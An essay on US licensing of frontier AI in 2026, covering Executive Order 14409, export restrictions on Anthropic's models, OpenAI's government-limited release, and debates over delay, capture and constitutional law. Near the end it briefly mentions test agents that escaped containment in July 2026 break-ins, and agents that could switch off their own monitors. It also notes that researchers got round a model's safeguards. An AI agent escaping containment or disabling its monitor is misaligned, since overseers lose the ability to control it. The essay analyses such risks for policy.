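ARI claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The administration's formal policy is voluntary. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to the signing of an order that disclaimed any mandatory authority, then dropped the order after a few last-minute calls.

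On 2 June, President Trump signed a similar order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' skill at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The agencies must also design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask the government whether a model under development was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The order does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. But this disclaimer applies only to the order's section on frontier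 models, and it doesn't take away powers that officials have under other laws.

The administration used one of those powers ten days later. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, and that Friday the Commerce Department's export control office restricted foreign access through a private "is-informed" letter, which places export limits on a single company (Schneider, *Emergency Pod*, 2026). A US official confirmed the letter in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

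The restrictions covered Fable 5 and a more powerful model, Mythos 5, and applied to foreign nationals both in the United States and abroad. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), so it affected work inside the company as well as public use.

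Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reported that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, wording that might also describe a licensing decision.

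OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, that it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at around 20 government-approved organisations. OpenAI objected to making this process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer networks. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad release. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it probably had little real choice because a competitor had just lost access to its newest models.

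ARI is right that the government has held up frontier models, and Anthropic's complaint about written support fits ARI's charge that the criteria are unspecified. But "regularly preventing" is too strong for these two cases, because one model was already public when the government acted and both developers could offer their models widely within three weeks. In practice, the government's actions worked like a licensing regime, but without the published standard, deadline and clear right of appeal that would have made its decisions predictable.

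### Delay and capture

A formal process could easily be slower than the 13 days that OpenAI waited. If a licensing authority can decide four cases a month but receives five, 12 cases would be waiting after a year, and a new applicant would wait three months. Applications will probably grow faster than the authority can hire specialists if AI makes research faster. Fees that rise with the number of applications would help pay for more reviewers, and published precedents would speed up routine cases.

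Fist and colleagues also argue that slowing the most dangerous research need not slow innovation overall, since companies could use the same people and chips for other work. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. This is a good answer to the public's concerns, but it won't reassure a company whose main product is waiting for approval.

Large companies could also use licensing to their advantage. If an application costs $5 million, that is 5% of a $100 million training budget but only 0.05% of a $10 billion one. ARI would limit its rules to developers that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP. That exempts small companies, including any that do dangerous work cheaply. A better rule might cover dangerous projects at companies of any size and charge small companies less for the review.

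Officials, as well as companies, could misuse the system. An official who can hold up a release without giving reasons can favour a political ally. Fist and colleagues therefore advise against creating a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse. Written criteria, court review and ControlAI's proposed commissioners from both parties would reduce that danger.

### Work abroad and work that nobody sees

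A strict national regime might push research into countries with weaker rules, or let foreign competitors catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. They conclude that a ban has to be global.

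The same estimate is a weaker objection to a narrow licensing scheme. A six-week review would take up less than a quarter of a six-month lead, and only if it delayed the company's most advanced work. A developer also can't move abroad quickly, because it would need data centres, electricity and thousands of specialised chips in the new country. Governments that control chip exports could refuse to supply a country that offered an escape from the rules. But repeated delays would add up, so the argument for licensing alone gets weaker as the high-risk tier covers more work.

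Small projects are harder to deal with. Suppose a group runs 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's treaty would allow outside a monitored facility, and each performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The group would reach 10^22 FLOP, the treaty's lower threshold, above which a run needs approval, in about two weeks. It would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, above which runs are prohibited. Inspectors could therefore miss a run that should have had approval, but a prohibited one would be difficult to complete on so few chips.

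Research on algorithms may leave even less evidence to find. A few people could test a better training method in small experiments, and the result might fit in a short document. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to uncover hidden work. A licensing scheme designed to catch every dangerous idea would need very intrusive surveillance. It would be more practical to impose controls when a developer applies an idea to a large training run or a powerful agent, although this will happen at a smaller scale as methods improve.

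### Constitutional limits in the United States

American courts might strike down some of these rules. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. The law on software is unsettled. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption software. A district court agreed that his software was speech, but the Supreme Court never considered the question.

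Even if speech protections apply, Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a licensing scheme for AI models with proper procedural safeguards. Secrecy rules for AI research would be much harder to defend. A rule that stops researchers from publishing their findings is a prior restraint, because it blocks speech before it happens. To justify it, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. There is a precedent in nuclear research, which Congress has long allowed officials to classify, but a danger that AI might pose in ten years would probably not be immediate enough.

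A tiered scheme could avoid much of this problem by regulating experiments rather than publication. It would still need a new law. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of great economic or political importance, so a president could not safely create a licensing system by executive order. Mark and Scher regard slow rulemaking as the biggest obstacle to licensing, because the technology could change before an agency finishes a rule. Congress could put the duty to seek permission in the law itself and let the agency use a faster procedure to update the technical criteria for when it applies.

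### Critics who reject the tiers

Some critics think regulators can't set or judge standards for frontier AI, but they draw opposite conclusions. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody, including regulators, knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably share human values. They cite a widespread view among experts that AI has around a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and they consider a licence to build such a system unacceptable.

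Their argument is strong if the tier includes systems that could escape human control permanently. An honest reviewer who didn't know what would make such a project safe would have to refuse every application. Licensing would then amount to a ban for as long as reviewers kept refusing, and MIRI doesn't trust them to do so under pressure from companies and governments. MIRI rejects licences only for the most dangerous work. Its own treaty sorts training runs into three bands and allows the middle one with permission.

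Dean Ball, a policy writer, opposes binding safety standards for now. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, written in early 2026, he argues that officials would probably write rules that made safety worse, and that trusting developers is the best available option. He wants private organisations to verify whether developers keep their promises, possibly as a condition of insurance. He discloses a small stake in an AI insurance start-up. He also warns that verification could become a box-checking exercise, come under the industry's influence or cost too much for new companies.

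The break-ins of July 2026 weakened the case for trusting developers, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had contained its test agents. Ball's doubts about officials are harder to dismiss, and a safety case would only partly address them. With a safety case, the developer would choose its own methods and explain why they were adequate. Officials wouldn't have to write detailed technical rules, but they would still need enough expertise to notice when an agent could switch off its own monitor.
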